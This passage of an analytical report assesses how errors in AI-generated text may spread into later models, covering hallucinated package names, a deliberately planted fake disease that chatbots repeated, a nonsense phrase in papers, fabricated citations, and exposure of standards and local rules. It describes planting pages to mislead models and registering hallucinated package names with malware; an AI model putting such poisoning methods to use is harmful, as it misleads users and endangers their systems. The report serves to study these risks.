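Most of the invented names (81%) were each produced by only one of the 16 models. This may be weaker evidence than it seems against premise 3, that the errors in generated text recur in the same form, because the figure counts each distinct name once, whether it appeared once or hundreds of times.

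Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The open model did no worse than the others. Only 104 of the 2,282 different invented names (less than 5%) came from all five models, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions (42%). The errors are therefore much less scattered than the 81% suggests when names are weighted by how often they appear.

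Just over half of the 104 names are one keystroke away from a real package. Churilov suspects that models learned some of the others from tutorials that call a package by an informal name. The shared names show which errors generated code would spread, but they aren't evidence that generated text caused those errors, because people could have written the tutorials.

#### New and little-used libraries

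Python and JavaScript are among the best-documented languages. Spracklen and colleagues found about 10% more invented packages when the questions concerned recent topics. Models are probably even less reliable on a library with one maintainer and a short manual. Small models also do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Supplying retrieved information cut this to 11.5%.

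Software is protected because code either runs or fails. If a package doesn't exist, the installer reports an error within seconds, and the developer looks for another one. But no error message appears when someone wrongly sets a pump's valve to 6 bar.

The protection fails if somebody registers the invented name, because the installer then installs whatever the package contains. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered within about six months, and at least one of the packages contained malware. A list of the shared names was accidentally public during that time, but this had no detectable effect on registrations. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed. Running the code also doesn't reveal an outdated security setting or a slightly wrong calculation.

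#### Fewer public questions

Much of the human text about programming comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. According to PPC Land (2026), which used the site's own database, monthly new questions peaked at 207,204 in March 2014. They had fallen to 3,314 by December 2025 and to 1,442 by July 2026, 99.3% below the peak.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
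| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

Chatbots are not the only cause of the decline. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that it began long before generative AI, and that a moderators' strike and changes to the site's rules on AI content also affected the later numbers.

At first, the site seemed to lose mainly questions it had already answered. Knowledge at Wharton describes research that found a 13.4% fall in posts on existing topics after ChatGPT's launch, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. Those figures imply that the site received roughly 43,000 questions combining topics in new ways each month before the rise. In July 2026 it received 1,442 questions in total, so these must have fallen too, by more than 96%.

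The archive of about 24 million questions is still available and covers older software well, but it contains little about libraries released in 2026. A library that accounted for one question in 10,000 would have had 218 questions in 2016 and would have about two in 2026 at the current rate. Developers now ask many of their questions in private chats that crawlers can't reach. For a new library, the public record may consist of its official documentation and text that models have generated from it.

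### Medicine

Medicine has maintained references and many people who check them, so Alber and colleagues could screen answers against an existing database. Coverage is thinner for rare diseases. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompts included the relevant signs and symptoms. The failures could come from a lack of knowledge or from poor reasoning, and the test doesn't show that generated pages contributed to them.

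#### An invented eye condition

The best-known medical case is bixonimania, a fake eyelid disorder supposedly caused by screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it in early 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. One preprint included a statement that the entire paper was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

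In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots given only the symptoms of the fake disease bixonimania suggested it after ruling out conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. A journal article then cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, which she believes made it look more real to the models. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* identifies the journal as *Cureus*, which later retracted the article.

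Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how text from Common Crawl reaches a model in training, but the speed of the result suggests that web search was at least partly responsible. Developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it, whereas a chatbot that searches the web can find a new page within days. If web search was responsible, bixonimania was a data void, like the obscure topics on which Guerra and colleagues planted pages, and the hoax is weak evidence about pretraining.

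The hoax was also unusual because it was publicly corrected. The preprint server removed both papers, and a Wikipedia article and many press reports now call bixonimania fake. The training data for a model today will probably contain more warnings about it than false claims. Journalists would not cover an accidental error about a real but rare disease, so the false claims could continue to outnumber the corrections.

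#### Herbal remedies

Herbal remedies combine several of the factors. Almost anyone might buy a guide to them, the author needs no qualification, and a model can write one in an afternoon. If a guide recommends the wrong dose of a harmless plant, nobody will notice, and if the plant is harmful, a reader who gets sick may blame something else. Reliable trials cover only some of the remedies in use, so A is small for many individual claims.

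Generated books don't reach a web corpus as easily as generated pages, because readers have to buy them. They can still get in through previews, reviews and blogs that repeat their claims. A developer that buys printed books in bulk by ISBN could also buy generated ones, since an ISBN doesn't show whether a model wrote the text. Keeping only text published before ChatGPT's release would exclude these books, but it would also exclude all newer medical research.

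### Research papers

Research papers are the authoritative documents on many subjects, so errors in them are harder to filter out than errors on unknown websites. A small example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to scans of two papers from the 1950s, in which software had joined words from neighbouring columns. It reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot.

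Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, still produced it. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that one investigator suspects a network of fraudsters copied machine-generated text from paper to paper.

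The case shows that a very large model can learn an error from a handful of documents. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, within the range of 100 to 300 billion that the earlier extrapolation gave for a fact with ten documents. The agreement may be a coincidence, since nobody knows how many copies of the phrase were in GPT-3's training data, and the snippets made recall easier. The original error came from a scanner, not a language model. The case resembles the worry about contamination only in its later part, when models may have helped put the phrase into new papers.

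Correcting it has been slow. The publisher Elsevier first defended the term and only later issued a correction. A developer could delete every document that contains the phrase, but this would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense.

#### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are far more common. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. Some real references fail to match, for instance because of a garbled title, so the researchers measured the unmatched share before language models were widely used and counted only the later increase. If 1.5% of references had failed to match before and 1.9% did now, the estimated share of invented references would be 0.4%.

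By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central (published medical papers), 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

An audit in *The Lancet* found a much lower rate of fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues did. According to a summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), one in 2,828 medical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit found about 1.4 fabricated references per affected paper over the whole period. If that average held in 2025, there was roughly one fabricated reference for every 320 papers that year. Zhao and colleagues'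 rate for PubMed Central, at about 51 references per paper, works out at roughly one for every seven papers, which is more than 40 times as high.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each team could count. The *Lancet* audit examined only references with an identifying number, and counted one as fabricated only if the number belonged to a different work and the title couldn't be found anywhere. Zhao and colleagues also include invented references without a number, but their excess could contain some ordinary errors that became more common after 2022. Both studies show a steep rise, though neither proves that a model wrote any particular reference.

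Counts from individual conferences also show a rise in invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) verified three cases in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

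Researchers disagree about how the errors are spread across papers. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers contain only a small proportion of unmatched references, and they reject the idea that a few bad papers are responsible. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references, all in four papers, with seven in one. Fifty papers of one type can't settle the question for 2.5 million. The answer matters for filtering because a developer could discard a few bad papers without losing much, but not a large share of recent science.

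#### What later models could learn from them

A model is unlikely to learn much from a fabricated reference that appears in only one paper. The danger is greater if the same fabricated reference appears in different papers. Zhao and colleagues' large audit could miss such references because it treated a title as real if several papers cited it consistently.

The errors had a common direction. The real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more than those in comparable real references. When a model lacks information about who studied an obscure question, it tends to name somebody famous, much as it might give an obscure pump the setting of a popular one.

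Journal publication removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. A filter that accepts papers from known publishers would keep these references. A detector of generated text wouldn't help either, since people may have written all the rest of the paper.

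Checking one reference by hand takes a minute or two, but software is still unreliable at it. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, of which 33 had problems. The most sensitive tool found 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, partly because the databases don't cover everything. False alarms like these would be more common in a sparse domain, where a paper may properly cite an old manual or a local report that no database lists.

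### Maintenance, standards and local rules

#### Equipment and trades

Equipment maintenance is exposed because little reliable text about it may be available for training. A crawler may miss a manual published as a PDF, or the manufacturer may give the manual only to authorised dealers. Technicians seldom write down their practical knowledge. Errors in generated text can also go unnoticed, because a wrong torque or pressure may cause no trouble for months.

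The commercial incentive varies widely within this domain. Millions of people search for help with washing machines, and a page that answers them can carry advertisements or links to spare parts. The network of sites about eggs and similar keywords described by He et al. shows that publishers will generate thousands of pages on one narrow subject. Common household equipment is therefore probably more exposed than industrial machinery, even though fewer documents exist about industrial machinery. Owners of popular appliances also post corrections, which should limit the damage for the most common faults but not for old or unusual models.

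Old crafts face a further difficulty because scholars now use language models to correct transcriptions of handwritten technical manuscripts. Badhe and colleagues cite work in which models inserted archaic letters from the wrong historical period. If the transcription is the only digital copy, a later model would learn the error as part of the source, as GPT-3 did with the badly scanned columns.

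#### Industrial standards

Standards are exposed even though experts write them and anybody with a copy can check a claim in minutes. The named body that maintains each standard usually sells the copies, so a crawler finds mostly summaries written by consultants, testing laboratories and equipment sellers who want customers. A model can generate such a summary without ever having had access to the standard.

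Revisions to standards make the problem worse. Suppose a new edition lowers a permitted temperature from 80 to 70 degrees. The new figure is behind a paywall, while hundreds of free pages still give the old one, and models trained on those pages will generate more like them. Jarvis and colleagues describe a similar effect in language, where frequent older usage persists and new terms are hard to get into a model. For standards, the remedy is fairly simple in principle, because the standards body could publish a free list of changed values or license its texts to developers.

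#### Local regulation

There are many local rules, and each has a single authoritative source. Badhe and colleagues report that models can do well on standard bar exams yet frequently invent answers about local statutes, lower-court procedures and seldom-cited cases. Different models are likely to make the same errors under these conditions. If national guidance requires 15 metres between a well and a septic tank, and one town requires 30, models that don't know the town's rule will probably give the national figure, which makes t close to 1.

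However, governments often publish their rules free on .gov sites, where surveys find little generated text. A chatbot that searches for the town's own page can get the right answer if the page is current and not a scanned image. Lawyers also have strong reasons to check a chatbot's answers. But a builder with a question about a septic tank may never consult a lawyer, and will see a confidently stated number with no sign that it comes from the national guidance rather than the town's rules.

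### Why weak scores don't prove contamination

Benchmarks that compare domains can show where models are unreliable now. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Maintenance, trades and standards have no domain of their own.

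Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, scores models from −100 to 100, adding points for correct answers, subtracting points for wrong ones, and counting refusals as zero. A model that gets 45 of 100 questions right and 55 wrong scores −10, while one that gets 30 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 60 scores 20. For a niche, this is a better measure than accuracy alone because wrong guesses lower the score.

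The company also breaks down the software results by programming language, but it rescales the scores within each language, so the chart can show which model scores best in a language but not which languages models are worst at. The package tests allow that comparison for Python and JavaScript. In Churilov's data, the five models invented 4.4% to 6.0% of the Python packages they mentioned and 1.7% to 2.9% of the JavaScript packages.

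These differences can't be traced to a cause from the results alone. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found the opposite order, with JavaScript worse than Python. Churilov tentatively attributes the reversal to Python's less regular naming conventions, which have nothing to do with generated text. Similarly, a model can fail on a rare disease because few documents describe it, or because those documents are behind a paywall.

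To show contamination, researchers would have to find a specific error on generated pages, then show that models trained after those pages appeared repeat it and that similar models trained earlier don't. Snoswell and colleagues did part of this for one phrase that GPT-3 had learned and GPT-2 hadn't, but GPT-2 was also far smaller, which may explain the difference.

### The domains compared

In the table, (M) marks an entry based on a measurement and (I) marks one inferred from the factors above. Every entry in the last column is a judgement of how likely generated errors are to come to outweigh good sources, not of how much harm a single error would do.

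| Domain | Authoritative supply | Incentive to generate | Ease of checking | Direct evidence of contamination | Judged exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used programming languages | Large archive, but new Stack Overflow questions down 99.3% (M) | High (I) | Easy, since most bad code fails (I) | Indirect: recent models invent 3.6–5.0% of package mentions (M) | Low |
| New or little-used libraries | Small, often one maintainer (I) | Low to medium (I) | Easy for names, harder for subtle faults (I) | Indirect: about 10% more invented packages on recent topics (M) | Medium |
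| Rare diseases | Small but maintained (I) | Medium (I) | Hard for patients, possible for specialists (I) | Indirect: chatbots repeated a planted disease (M) | Medium |
| Herbal remedies | Few reliable trials for many claims (I) | High (I) | Hard (I) | Inference only (I) | High |
| Research papers | Large and maintained (I) | High, since careers depend on publishing (I) | Easy for one reference, but the most sensitive tool flagged half of the good ones (M) | Estimated 0.21–1.91% of references invented in August 2025 (M) | Medium |
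| Household equipment repair | Few manuals per model, some useful forums (I) | High (I) | Requires the machine or its manual (I) | Inference only (I) | High |
| Specialised industrial equipment | Very small, often restricted (I) | Low (I) | Requires the machine or its manual (I) | Inference only (I) | Medium |
| Industrial standards | Good, but mostly behind paywalls (I) | Medium (I) | Easy with a copy, hard without one (I) | Inference only (I) | Medium to high |
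| Local regulation | One official source per place, often free (I) | Medium (I) | Easy if the current text is online (I) | Inference only (I) | Medium |
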